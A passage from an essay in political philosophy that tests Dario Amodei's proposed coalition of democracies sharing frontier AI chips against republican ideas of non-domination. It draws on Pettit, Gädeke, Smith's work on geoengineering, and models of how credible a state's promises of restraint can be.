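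It also matters what the coalition asks for in return. If a government loses its chips because it plans to use them to spy on its whole population, the penalty is rather like a criminal one, and few people will mind that the government can't comfortably refuse the coalition's terms. But Amodei's coalition is also a defence pact. A country might be willing to renounce AI-powered repression and accept every safety standard, but not to join a military alliance. Some countries value neutrality highly. Switzerland, for example, didn't join the United Nations until 2002. If the coalition sold chips to any country that accepted the standards, whether or not it joined the pact, the penalty would apply much more narrowly to the conduct that is supposed to justify it.

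Buchanan and Keohane similarly call a weak democracy's participation in the World Trade Organization "hardly voluntary" and don't think its consent is enough to make the organization legitimate. Many signatures would be equally weak evidence that Amodei's coalition dominates nobody, especially if most came after chip shipments stopped.

Even a country that wants to join a coalition needs someone to admit it. NATO is open to European democracies, but every existing member must agree, and Sweden waited nearly two years after applying in 2022, mostly because Turkey and Hungary delayed their approval. If members of an AI coalition could turn down applicants for any reason, an outsider's option to join would depend on their permission. Amodei doesn't say who would decide whether an applicant had met the standards. He is more careful about companies. He wants governments to be able to block a dangerous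 AI model, but only because of four specific risks and with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Applicant countries would presumably want the same protections.

Membership might not end a country's dependence on the strongest member either. AI Directory reports that the United States blocked exports of Anthropic's newest models for security reasons, and that Amodei then urged the leaders of the G7 democracies to "resist the temptation to splinter". In his essay, members promise to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, but he mentions no such promise for models. Each member would also keep full authority over its own affairs, so a small member could have plenty of chips but no right to the best models.

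### Ryan's criticism and a reply

Amodei's plan soon drew criticism from people who want something broader. Jordan Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an article for the Toda Peace Institute, praises Amodei for accepting that governments should be able to stop dangerous AI systems from reaching the market, but is much less happy with the international half of the essay. Ryan says Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons but forgets what governments built to control them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections were designed for rivals as well as friends, while Amodei's coalition is a closed group that might open up later.

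Ryan thinks a closed group would lack verification and legitimacy. Verification requires inspectors to see the places where the risks are, which may not be the places where governments already trust each other. A biological weapon designed with AI in an excluded country could kill people in every member state. Legitimacy, he says, requires that people who are expected to follow rules have had some part in making them. He adds that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as possible recipients of benefits, although many are badly exposed to AI-related attacks because they have weak cyber defences and few spare hospital beds.

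His complaint about legitimacy is close to the republican one. But he argues largely on practical grounds that countries won't cooperate with rules they had no hand in writing. A club with a large enough lead might not need their cooperation, and a republican would then object even more strongly.

Ryan makes four proposals. The UN General Assembly should start a process on verifying frontier AI before the next big jump in capability. The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks should have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. Experts should draw on arms control to design inspections that can work between governments that distrust each other. And a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition should have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

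Amodei's supporters could begin their reply with the nuclear example. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons and bars all its other members from having them. Its membership is broad, but the small club within it kept most of its power over everyone else. Many countries joined anyway, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament that has not yet been fulfilled. So broad participation doesn't guarantee non-domination, and countries will sometimes accept unequal terms if they get something for it.

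Speed is probably the supporters' best argument. Ryan himself mentions the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members spent about a decade negotiating a system of inspections before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. He concludes that governments should start early on AI. But if Amodei is right that extremely powerful systems may be a year or two away, a ten-year negotiation would end years too late, and one powerful country could still walk out.

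A universal body would also give repressive governments a say over the rules against repression. Buchanan and Keohane reject the idea that an institution needs the consent of all states, because such a requirement would give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies". But they also think weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states inside an institution than from powerful states acting outside one. That supports Ryan, since a coalition of a few strong countries is fairly close to powerful states acting on their own.

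Ryan seems right about verification. The coalition could demand inspections from any country that wanted its chips, and it might learn a lot that way. But it would most want to inspect laboratories in the countries it set out to contain, and their governments would get no chips and so have no reason to let inspectors in. Anthropic says a large lead would help its efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts. A government that is behind may be more willing to talk, but it may also be more inclined to hide what it is doing.

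Three of Ryan's four proposals are compatible with a coalition. Democracies could share chips among themselves while taking part in UN talks, paying for research on inspections and letting vulnerable countries help write the standards. The fourth proposal, giving a wider body the authority to restrict the technology, is the one a republican would care about most, and democracies could not easily adopt it while keeping control of the technology.

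### Reducing domination or never imposing it

Even if the coalition dominates some peoples, and neither open membership nor a UN process will change that soon, its supporters can still say that it prevents something worse. In his 2010 article, Pettit calls it a pro tanto evil to dominate a representative state, meaning one whose people have effective means to control what it says and does, but he allows that guarding other peoples can justify it. Pettit gives only representative states a claim of their own against domination, a limit that Gädeke (2016) disputes. His view therefore doesn't rule out the coalition in advance, and whether the coalition is justified depends on what and whom it would protect.

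One way to answer is to add up the domination in each possible future and choose the future with the smallest total. In a world of 100 peoples, for example, we could score the severity of domination from 0 to 10, based on how many important choices a power can interfere with and how weak the checks on it are.

| Future | Peoples dominated | Severity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no club, and a hostile state gains the lead | 60 | 8 | 480 |
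| A club with narrow powers stops the hostile state | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| A club with a lead in everything stops the hostile state | 70 | 8 | 560 |

The narrow club scores much better on non-domination than the alternatives. The club with a general lead scores worse than the hostile state, although almost everybody would rather live under the club. This is because the scores leave out how well the powerful party behaves, as they must if a kind master dominates as much as a cruel one. Someone who prefers this club is valuing something other than non-domination, such as lives saved or repression avoided. That preference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the club reduces domination.

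Amodei's fear of permanent repression could change the result. If the hostile state also supplied 30 local rulers with surveillance systems and drones, and each ruler's power over his own people scored 9, the hostile future's score would rise by 270 points to 750. The club with a general lead would then be the lesser evil even on a strict count of domination. It would still be far worse than the narrow club, so its supporters would have to show that a narrower one couldn't achieve the same purpose.

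The totals also depend on how likely the hostile future is. The narrow club would certainly dominate 20 peoples, adding 60 to the total, to remove a risk of adding 480. It would therefore reduce the expected total only if the hostile state otherwise had more than a 12.5 per cent chance of winning. Amodei would surely put the chance higher than that, and he may be right. But each side in an AI race can do this calculation with the other side as the hostile state. A Chinese official who believed that the United States was the greater danger could justify a Chinese club in the same way, and if both countries acted on this reasoning, the race that made them afraid would speed up.

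Some people will think this calculation is a mistake because non-domination is a rule about how to treat people, which nobody may break even to reduce the number of times that others break it. They might point out that enslaving one village would be wrong even if it kept slavers away from three others. In his 1997 book on republicanism, Pettit instead treats non-domination as a goal to promote, which fits his willingness to let the protection of some peoples justify power over others.

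It matters who the 20 peoples are. If they are among the 60 that the hostile state would have dominated, the club lowers the severity of their domination from 8 to 3. They still have no control over the club, but they can hardly complain that it sacrificed them for others. If they would otherwise have been free, they can make that complaint. A real coalition would probably affect peoples of both kinds. A small democracy next to an aggressive power might gain a great deal even without joining, while Uruguay might lose access to chips to prevent a threat that would never have reached it. The total of 60 is the same in either case, so it seems better to ask how the club could justify its power to each people separately.

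An absolute ban on imposing domination also has a drawback. If the democracies kept to it, they would avoid wronging Uruguay, but 60 peoples might fall under the hostile state. Most people who believe in moral rules of this kind accept that a large enough disaster can justify breaking them. A republican could likewise keep non-domination as a minimum condition with an exception for emergencies. But the club would usually be the one to declare the emergency, and the emergency Amodei uses to justify a coalition might never end.

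### What a minimum standard should include

Buchanan and Keohane propose a minimum standard of legitimacy for international bodies, though they had in mind institutions such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council. They call a body legitimate if it has the right to rule. Ruling, in their sense, includes both making rules and penalizing those who break them or rewarding those who keep them. Amodei's coalition would do both with countries that wanted its chips, so it would need to be legitimate in this sense even though it wouldn't be a world government.

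Buchanan and Keohane set the bar for legitimacy below justice because people disagree too much about what justice requires, and because if everybody withheld support from unjust institutions, there would be no institutions left to improve. Their first requirement is "minimal moral acceptability", which means that a body must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, including physical security, subsistence and freedom from slavery and forced occupations. The body should also provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, and broadly do what it says it does. The continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights is normally necessary too, but not sufficient.

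A well-behaved AI coalition could easily meet this standard. It wouldn't kill or starve anyone, and it might protect many people from governments that would. Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge that a ban on violating basic rights is "unresponsive to the familiar complaint that rich countries unfairly dominate" international institutions. To address this, they would require institutions to give outsiders enough information to challenge what the institutions do, and to be willing to revise even the terms of their own accountability. Those terms matter because accountability to the wrong people doesn't help. The World Bank, for example, has long answered to its biggest donors, which hasn't ensured much of a hearing for the people who live with its decisions.

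At present, a body has to show that it doesn't violate certain rights. If non-domination were added to the minimum, it would also have to show that it couldn't interfere with people's important choices at will, so a record of respecting those rights would no longer be enough. A coalition with a very large lead would fail unless something outside it constrained it, and some existing institutions might fail too.

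Buchanan and Keohane would probably worry that requiring non-domination asks too much. They want a standard that people with very different moral views can accept, and philosophers such as Carter and Kramer don't agree that unused power takes freedom away. But the existing minimum already contains something close to non-domination. It forbids slavery, which is usually understood to violate human rights even when the owner is gentle. People who accept this already object to one kind of unchecked power, whatever its holder does with it. They may not accept, though, that a state's power over a foreign people is enough like an owner's power over a slave to be objectionable for the same reason.

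The addition might also be less rigid than it sounds. Buchanan and Keohane allow that in extraordinary circumstances a body could fail one or two of their requirements and still be legitimate. There would have to be no feasible alternative, life without the body would have to be bad enough, and the body would need the means and political will to correct the fault. A coalition that dominated outsiders might therefore be acceptable for a time if the alternative were a hostile state with the same lead. But its members would have to be working to bring their power under control, and a plan for an "eternal 1991" would count heavily against them.

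Outsiders would have trouble telling whether the members were making that effort. Buchanan and Keohane suggest treating persistent secrecy as a bad sign, as a buyer would if the seller of a used car refused to let a mechanic look at it. This is harder to apply to AI, where there are good reasons not to publish everything. Releasing the details of how its models could help someone make a virus would not make a club more legitimate. But a club could use the same excuse to withhold nearly anything, so it would need some way to let people it hadn't chosen inspect what it keeps secret.

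### Acting without the world's consent

Solar geoengineering, like AI, would let a few states act on everybody at once. It would cool the planet by reflecting more sunlight back into space, and the best-known method is to spray tiny sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. A medium-sized country or a group of small ones could afford it, and it might work within months. It might also disrupt rainfall, probably most of all in Africa and Asia, and leave millions of people short of food or water. No existing world body could give permission on everyone's behalf.

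The philosopher Patrick Taylor Smith (2021), in *Who May Geoengineer*, asks whether anybody could be justified in going ahead regardless. His example is Oceania, an imaginary island nation that will disappear under the sea unless it cools the planet. Smith denies that this would be self-defence, because some of the emissions that threaten the island come from people escaping dire poverty, who are doing nothing wrong, and because cooling the planet would move the danger onto other innocent people. Smith thinks a man may perhaps shoot at a gangster who is trying to kill him, even if a stray bullet might hit someone, but may not trick the gangster into killing a neighbour instead.

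A club of AI states that limited itself to stopping a hostile government from getting advanced chips would have a better claim to self-defence than Oceania, because it could target the source of the threat. A general lead in AI can't be targeted this way, because it gives the club power over Uruguay as well as the hostile state, whether or not anyone wanted that.

Smith thinks Oceania's best justification is that it would be carrying out a kind of revolution. In his view, high-emitting countries dominate low-emitting ones, which have no lawful way to hold them to account in time. Oceania may break the usual rules to change that relationship, but only if it is open and sincere about its aims, gives the peoples most likely to suffer a part in the decision, and accepts some losses of its own to spare them. It must also succeed in making the relationship less dominating, because a revolution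 that fails has only violated people's rights, however promising it looked beforehand.

The coalition's supporters could learn something from these conditions, but they can't easily use the permission, because Smith gives it to the dominated. He is suspicious of rich, high-emitting countries that offer to geoengineer on behalf of the vulnerable, and writes that "it compounds domination if we allow dominators to speak for the dominated". The leading members of an AI coalition would be in much the same position as those countries. If anything, his argument might favour an excluded people that smuggled chips or copied the club's models, although missing out on the best AI is much less serious than losing one's country to the sea.

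In *Who May Geoengineer II*, a follow-up outline, Smith admits that his view has an awkward result. The countries with the best claim to use geoengineering, such as the Marshall Islands, are the least able to do it, and those that could do it have the weakest claim. He likes the idea of rich countries helping poor ones build their own capacity, but very small nations will never have the engineers. So he considers delegation, in which vulnerable countries might authorise a capable group to cool the planet for them, much as Estonia relies on NATO because it can't defend itself against Russia alone.

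Delegation is probably the most promising idea here for a club that wants to protect outsiders without dominating them. Smith points out that a country can delegate one task and keep control of the rest. An excluded people might ask the club to watch for AI-designed pathogens or defend its power grid without accepting the club's authority over what it builds or whom it trades with. If the people kept control of the arrangement, the club would be acting on their instructions, as Ulysses's crew did when they tied him up.

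Keeping control would be hard. Smith asks whether the Marshall Islands could control an agent as powerful as the European Union or Elon Musk's companies. He suggests releasing money in stages, holding regular independent audits and settling in advance who decides whether the job is finished. But money would give an excluded country little control over a richer club that didn't need it. Estonia is also a misleading model in one respect, because it has a seat and a vote in NATO, while an excluded people by definition has neither in the club.

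Outsiders may also disagree with one another. Suppose 14 of the 20 peoples in the earlier example asked the club to stop a hostile state and the other 6 refused. The club could justify its power to the 14 much better than it could with the argument in Amodei's essay, but it would have no new justification to offer the 6. The systems it built at their neighbours' request would work just as well against them.

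## Whether states, peoples or individuals are dominated

Before accusing a club of dominating a country, we need to know who in the country has the complaint. If 14 of 20 peoples ask the club for protection and 6 refuse it, their governments do the asking and refusing, and some of those governments don't speak for the people they rule. If states are the victims, a dictator who can't buy chips has the same complaint as an elected parliament that can't. If only individuals are, neither government has a complaint, and each person would have to show what the club could do to her own life. Peoples might also have complaints as groups, even when their governments have no right to complain for them.

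In his 2026 paper, Pettit is willing to assume that dominating a group matters only because of its effect on the individuals in it. His main critic on state domination, the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, agrees in *The Domination of States* (2016), although she thinks he leaves too many states unprotected. They disagree about how power over a state affects the people who live there.

### Pettit's division of states

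Pettit thinks that dominating a state affects its citizens through their control of their own government. Suppose a democratic parliament wants to ban AI tutors from primary schools but drops the bill because the club sells most of the tutors and might retaliate. Every voter had a share in controlling that decision, and the club now has some of that control, even though nobody has interfered with any particular voter. In the 2016 article, Pettit says that a dominated state will to some extent "channel that external power into their lives". He doesn't object in the same way to limits that a state chooses to accept, for example by signing a treaty.

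This argument gives a representative state a claim against outside domination, but it doesn't obviously give one to a dictatorship, whose subjects had no control to lose. As Gädeke explains, Pettit denies this claim to oppressive states, which don't let their people control them, and to ineffective states, which can't provide basic services. He wants the international order to serve the individuals in these states, and says it would be "madness" to treat the states' non-domination as an ideal, because that could protect a government while it murdered its people.

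Pettit allows that a government that isn't fully democratic may still represent its people in a weaker sense if it is effective and doesn't oppress anyone, roughly because its attitudes are a fair guide to theirs. He also holds that every people has a valid claim against outside domination, however its state is organised. A dictator's subjects therefore have a claim that the dictator lacks, though it is hard to see how anyone could protect a people from foreign power without also protecting its state.

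Even a representative state has a claim only over what Pettit calls sovereign liberties, which are choices that every people could make at the same time. A person's basic liberties are likewise choices that every citizen could enjoy together. Sovereign liberties don't include attacking a neighbour, oppressing one's own people, or "one-sidedly contributing to global bads" such as climate change and antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

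Pettit doesn't discuss AI here, but a club might argue that building frontier AI belongs on the list of global bads, since a single careless laboratory could endanger everyone. Stopping other countries from building it would then not take away any liberty they had a claim to. But the club's own members are building it too. If it is too dangerous for all peoples to do at once, it isn't a sovereign liberty for the club's members either, and they would need permission from a wider international order to continue. The argument also covers only the building of frontier AI. All peoples can run their own hospitals and set their own taxes at the same time, so it doesn't justify the club having power over those.

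### Gädeke's reply

Gädeke begins with a theory of group agency that Pettit developed with the philosopher Christian List. Suppose a parliament has three parties of equal size, and all agree that the country should build a national AI model if and only if it would be safe and affordable.

| | Is it safe? | Is it affordable? | Should the country build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First party | Yes | Yes | Yes |
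| Second party | Yes | No | No |
| Third party | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each party is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. To act as a single agent, the parliament has to notice this and decide which answer to change. It might then build a model that two of the three parties oppose. The country's view would then differ from most of its members' views, even though only its members produced it.

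Gädeke infers that an outsider can dominate people in what they do together while leaving each of them alone in private life. For example, an orchestra can choose to play Mahler's Fifth Symphony, and a state can choose to provide free health care, but no single musician or citizen can do either. If a foreign power can block the health service, the citizens lack secure control over a choice they can only make as a group. Doctors and chronically ill people may also find it harder to plan their own lives, but Gädeke treats that as a separate harm.

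Gädeke argues that even a dictator's subjects, who take no part in the state's decisions, still have constitutive power, the power to bring the state under their control and start governing themselves. She imagines a brutal dictatorship, A, which a much stronger neighbour, B, dominates. Rebels overthrow A's dictator and try to build a state that dominates nobody, but B is as strong as before, so they can build only what B will tolerate. B was therefore limiting the people's constitutive power even before the revolution. Gädeke says the same of foreign lenders that can demand changes to a country's institutions in return for urgently needed loans. The people can protest against the lenders, but they can't take control of them as they might of their own government.

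If this is right, dominating any state also dominates its people, at least in their constitutive power. Pettit could accept that and still think dominating a state is sometimes worthwhile, because controlling an oppressive state may free its subjects from worse domination at home. Laborde and Ronzoni say something similar about exceptional cases.

In the second step of her argument, Gädeke gives three reasons why gains in individual freedom can't justify dominating a state. First, the gains are hard to measure, partly because a repressive state may still protect its people's currency and contracts against powerful foreigners, and because outside pressure can strengthen the local elite. Second, it is unclear who should estimate them. If a powerful state can make the estimate itself, Gädeke says, it already dominates the weaker one, whatever it concludes. Third, domination is a lasting relationship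 and, unlike a single act of interference, can't be used selectively for one task.

Gädeke's argument about who decides doesn't prove quite as much as she wants. She is right that a good reason for having unchecked power doesn't make the power checked. But Pettit can agree and reply that the power is bad but outweighed by something else. Her argument does show that we shouldn't rely on the dominator's own estimate of whether it is outweighed. The point about lasting relationships is a more serious problem for a club, because a general lead in AI would probably outlast the emergency that was supposed to justify it.

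Gädeke wants every state to belong to shared international institutions. These could authorise interference in a member state's affairs, including a dictatorship's, without giving anyone unchecked power over that state.

### Three excluded countries

Gädeke doesn't discuss AI either, but her view and Pettit's can be applied to three invented countries outside a club. The first is a democracy without frontier AI, the second is an autocracy that has the engineers and chips to build it, and the third is a state so weak that it can't keep clinics open outside its capital. The club can cut off foreign AI services to all three and disable their data centres, and nothing outside the club checks this power.

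| Excluded country | Who has a claim on Pettit's view | Who has a claim on Gädeke's view |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy without frontier AI | The state, on behalf of its people | The state, on behalf of its people |
| Autocracy able to build frontier AI | The people, but not the state | The people, and so the state must be protected too |
| State too weak to provide basic services | The people, but not the state | The people, and so the state must be protected too |

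They agree about the democracy. Its complaint is about the club's power over it, and merely lacking the best AI would not give it that complaint. Pettit's test for this kind of relationship is whether the representatives of different countries can talk straight to each other. The democracy's trade minister should be able to tell the club that one of its safety standards is badly designed, without adopting what Pettit calls "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant". If she has to praise the standard first because the club might otherwise shut down her country's data centres, the relationship fails the test.

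Pettit and Gädeke disagree most about the autocracy. On Pettit's view, its ruler can't complain in his own right if the club stops a shipment of chips, but on Gädeke's view, the people can complain even if they hate him. If they overthrew him in five years, the club could still disable their data centres. It might promise to treat a new democracy better, but the people would then be choosing a government knowing the club had to approve of it.

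However, AI also creates a serious problem for Gädeke's view. Constitutive power is worth having only if the people have some chance of using it, and Amodei fears that drones and AI surveillance could make it impossible to overthrow a ruler. An autocrat with frontier AI might therefore destroy the power Gädeke wants to protect, which gives anyone who values that power a good reason to keep such systems away from autocrats. Gädeke could accept this aim but insist that shared institutions carry it out, though no existing institution seems able to do so.

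Pettit and Gädeke differ less in practice about the weak state than the table suggests. Pettit wants outsiders to help its people in a way that gets the state "back to par rather than leaving it in a dependent position", and he wants several states to act together so that no single benefactor can dominate. Gädeke wants the funds guaranteed so that they don't depend on the donors' goodwill. Both would object if the club ran the country's clinics with its own AI and could withdraw it at will.

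Pettit and Gädeke might disagree if the country's health minister turned the AI down. He might be taking bribes from another supplier, or he might reasonably fear that the club would keep the patients' records. Pettit could give the refusal little weight, since the minister's government doesn't properly represent the patients. Gädeke would give it more, because even a feeble government may be the only body able to bargain for them. Pettit's view is more convincing while an epidemic is killing people, but Gädeke's becomes the stronger one once the club has been running the clinics for ten years.

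### Subjects who might welcome the club

Suppose the club secretly disables the computers that the autocracy's police use to track dissidents. Many of the ruler's subjects would be delighted, and it seems odd to say that the club has wronged them.

But welcoming interference isn't the same as controlling it. Ulysses told his crew to tie him up, whereas these people only learn afterwards that the club has done something they like. Their wishes are also hard to know, because people under surveillance have good reason to lie to pollsters. And they may approve of what the club did without wanting it to have the power to do it. Suppose that in an honest secret ballot, 80 per cent would approve of disabling the police computers, but only 35 per cent would want the club to stay able to disable any computer in the country. Then at least 45 per cent would approve of the act without wanting the club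 to keep that power. The club might not be able to offer them that, since a method that works on police computers may well work on hospital computers too. It could give up the method by publishing the weakness it used, but the police would presumably be among the first to fix their machines.

Pettit's theory could allow the operation. Pettit says states should protect people from oppression by their own government "when collateral costs allow", and that the aim should be to get that government working properly again. The states involved should act together, led by international organisations, and should rely on widely recognised standards, such as established human rights, instead of their own ideals. Rescuing dissidents from torture could meet these conditions. Stopping the autocracy from ever having advanced AI would be harder to justify in this way, because it would also restrict whatever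 government came next.

Gädeke would ask what happened to the ruler afterwards. She cites the philosopher Rainer Forst on "multiple domination", in which rulers dominate their own people while foreign powers partly dominate those rulers and also work with them. A club that could switch off an autocrat's police computers could also offer to leave them on in return for cheap minerals or a military base. Great powers have often preferred an obedient autocrat to an unpredictable democracy. In 1953, for example, the United States and Britain helped overthrow Iran's elected prime minister, which left the shah far more powerful.

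This is a good reason to distrust the club, but Gädeke's alternative also has drawbacks. The shared institutions she wants would take years to build, and the autocrat would be a member of them. If nobody could act in the meantime, the dissidents would stay in prison. Pettit's approach would help them sooner, but at the risk of exposing them to a second dominator.

### Who judges which states are representative

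Suppose the club adopts Pettit's theory and sincerely promises not to dominate any representative state. It then has to decide which states are representative. Of 40 excluded states, perhaps 15 are clearly democracies and 10 are clearly tyrannies. The other 15 are harder to classify. One holds elections but has jailed the main opposition leader, and another has an unelected government that most of its people seem to like.

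The club could easily abuse this judgment. Its members would trade with some of the 15 and compete with others, so they could benefit from finding that a competitor didn't represent its people. The clear democracies would have reason to worry as well. If one of them elected a government that taxed the club's companies heavily, the club might start to question whether the election had been fair. If a state has a claim against the club only while the club agrees that it does, the state still depends on the club's goodwill. The club therefore can't be the one to apply Pettit's division of states, even if the division is correct.

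Pettit's safeguards include requirements that states act together and that they use widely recognised standards. Acting together wouldn't help much if taken literally, because a club already consists of several states. But Pettit's reason for requiring it is that a single benefactor might make people depend on its goodwill, and ten governments acting as one could do the same. The requirement to use widely recognised standards is more useful, since outsiders could at least check the club's decisions against them. In a footnote, Pettit adds that a government may have to meet a higher standard to be safe from justified revolution than from justified foreign intervention. A government could then be bad enough for its own people to overthrow but not bad enough for a club to interfere with, which would protect many of the 15 doubtful cases.

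He also sees a practical case for treating some states that aren't fully representative as if they were. A government that signs international agreements may come under pressure to live up to them, and its citizens can appeal to the bodies that oversee those agreements. Gädeke concedes that this brings his proposals close to hers. But she objects that a status granted for practical reasons can be suspended for the same kind of reasons, and she considers the power to suspend it to be itself a form of domination.

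Her own rule, that no state may be dominated, doesn't require anyone to sort states into representative and unrepresentative ones. That is a considerable advantage, because the club would most likely do the sorting and has much to gain from the result. Somebody would still have to decide when a state had behaved badly enough to justify interference, and autocrats would have a say in the institutions that decided it. But a state accused of oppression would keep its membership while it answered the charge, and any new government its people installed would keep that membership too.

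## Limits the club could place on its own power

The shared institutions that Gädeke wants might take decades to build. In the meantime, a club that sincerely wanted to stop dominating outsiders might try to limit its own power, but it would need others who could enforce those limits if it later changed its mind.

### Reassuring a rival

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) contains the fullest list of possible limits, though it is about the United States rather than a club. A rival such as China might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war, if it believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and would use it to threaten other countries' survival, which the paper calls "trampling". Patell and Guest aren't sure that such an advantage is possible, but the fear of it could be dangerous anyway. To prevent a war, they look for ways the United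 States could show that it wouldn't trample anyone even if it could, a policy they call restraint.

They don't discuss republican freedom, so judging their measures by whether those measures would end domination goes beyond their argument. Some measures that would calm a rival would do little for anyone's freedom. They use "restraint" to cover only threats to a country's survival, so a perfectly restrained United States could still have the power to shut down a foreign tax office. Their argument also gives the United States no reason to reassure a country that couldn't start a war with it, so China might get elaborate guarantees while Uruguay got none.

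Patell and Guest need rivals to feel secure enough not to attack, but a rival could feel secure by mistake. That mistake would not remove domination, which depends on what the powerful party can actually do.

### When a limit counts as a check

Republican theorists disagree about whether published rules are enough to check power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) quotes a relevant story from Lovett's earlier work. One group holds nearly all the power in a society. The weaker groups can't challenge it, so they ask only that it write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The powerful group agrees, since the rules will favour it anyway. Lovett thought even this would reduce domination, however unjust the rules were. Pettit would say the weaker groups are still dominated, because they have no control over the rules.

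An AI club could likewise publish a rule that, for example, its members would cut off a country's AI services only for five listed reasons and after 90 days' notice. Lovett could call this progress if the club really could not ignore the rule or rewrite it overnight. A country whose hospitals could manage for only two weeks without the club's models would at least have time to prepare, though it would have had no say in choosing the five reasons.

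Assessing a limit means asking who can lift it, whether outsiders can see that it still holds, and whether they can trigger it themselves when the club misbehaves. Lovett's standard requires a limit that the club can't lift at will and that everyone knows about. Pettit also wants the people affected to have control. In *Democratic control* (2013), he says that citizens need an influence over their state that is "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious". An influence that depended on the state's willingness to listen would hardly be unconditioned.

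The most important question about a limit is who can lift it. If the club can lift it whenever it likes, outsiders still depend on the club's goodwill and are still dominated. If it can't, the other two questions help show how much the limit is worth. A limit that outsiders can't see may restrain the club, but outsiders will keep flattering the club in case it doesn't.

### What makes a promise binding

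The easiest limit for the club to adopt is a promise. Patell and Guest give two reasons why a promise about a future lead in AI is unusually hard to believe.

One difficulty is called the power-shift problem. A country's promise to limit its power has to hold after the country has become far more powerful, when losses that would hurt it today may seem trivial. A $100 billion fine would be serious for any government now, but perhaps not for one whose economy AI had multiplied by ten.

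The other problem is type shift. In game theory, a government's "type" is how much it wants to exploit its advantage. This can change, because elections replace leaders and leaders may want more once they can get it, but standard models assume that it never does. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival that trusts the present government still attacks if the chance of a change for the worse is greater than its loss from war divided by its loss from being trampled. If the rival would lose 20 from war and 200 from being trampled, it holds back as long as the chance is no more than 10 per cent. A 9 per cent chance is therefore low enough for peace, but a republican would point out that it still leaves the rival at the other side's mercy.

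States usually try to make promises believable by accepting a loss or the risk of one. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways of doing this. Leaders can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through, typically because voters will be angry. Or they can sink costs by spending money up front, for example to mobilize troops.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these two kinds of cost differ both in when they fall and in whether they depend on what the state does next. Combining those differences in other ways gives two more kinds. Installment costs fall in the future whatever the state does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's territory, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year. Reducible costs are paid now, but the state can recover them later by acting in a certain way. A government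 that builds bomb shelters, for instance, recovers some of the cost only if it goes to war and uses them. Patell and Guest reverse this example, so that the state recovers the cost by keeping the peace.

To see why the differences matter, suppose the club has promised not to interfere with an excluded country's power grid and would gain 100 by breaking the promise.

| Cost attached to the promise | Club's result if it keeps its word | Club's result if it breaks its word | What pays better |
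|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | Breaking it |
| Tied hands: lose 30 for breaking it | 0 | 70 | Breaking it |
| Tied hands: lose 120 for breaking it | 0 | −20 | Keeping it |
| Sunk cost: pay 120 now either way | −120 | −20 | Breaking it |
| Installment cost: pay 120 later either way | −120 | −20 | Breaking it |
| Reducible cost: deposit 120 now, returned if the club keeps its word | 0 | −20 | Keeping it |

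The promise binds the club only if the club would lose more than it gained by breaking it. A loss that the club suffers whether or not it breaks the promise lowers both results by the same amount, so breaking the promise still leaves the club 100 better off.

Patell and Guest show that sunk costs also fail to reveal whether the club is well-meaning or aggressive. In ordinary signalling, a resolved government will spend more than a bluffing one, so others can tell them apart by what they spend. Here, an aggressive club would match anything a well-meaning club was willing to spend. Suppose the club would lose 50 if a rival attacked. A well-meaning club would spend up to 50 to prevent the attack. An aggressive club would spend up to 150, because it would avoid the attack and then collect its 100.

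For a republican, this is less of a loss than it seems, because even a perfect signal of good intentions would prove only that the master was kind. With the penalty of 120, a well-meaning club and an aggressive one would both make the promise and keep it. Outsiders therefore couldn't infer the club's intentions from the promise, but it would still hold if those intentions changed, which is the protection republicans want.

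A penalty that large is hard to find. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country gained by it. Other governments can normally retaliate because they expect to deal with each other again, but a state with a decisive advantage may no longer need their cooperation. It would still have some reason to keep its promises, since most governments would rather be admired than feared. But if AI raised the gain from 100 to 1,000, a penalty of 120 would no longer deter anyone.

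Installment costs are also weaker when a state can stop paying them because, as Quek points out, the payments then need a binding promise of their own. If the club pledged to fund an excluded country's cyberdefences every year, it could cancel the next payment. The defences already built would still make interference harder, but the club would then be limited by those defences rather than by the expense.

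### What the nuclear powers promised

Nuclear-armed states have made promises of this sort for decades. When other countries gave up the right to nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, many wanted protection from the five states that kept theirs. Nuclear powers responded with security assurances. In a positive assurance, a nuclear power promises to help a country if it suffers a nuclear attack. In a negative assurance, it promises not to use nuclear weapons against the country. By 1995 all five had given negative assurances in some form.

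Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but fear of retaliation and general horror at the weapons would explain that just as well as these promises do. The states that made the promises can also withdraw them on their own. In 2010 the United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that were complying with their non-proliferation obligations. The United States would decide which countries were complying, and it reserved the right to change the promise if biological weapons became a greater threat. The Soviet Union pledged in 1982 never to use nuclear weapons first. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993, and no other country could stop it.

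Ukraine received the best-known assurances. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and in Budapest on 5 December 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum promising to respect its independence and existing borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

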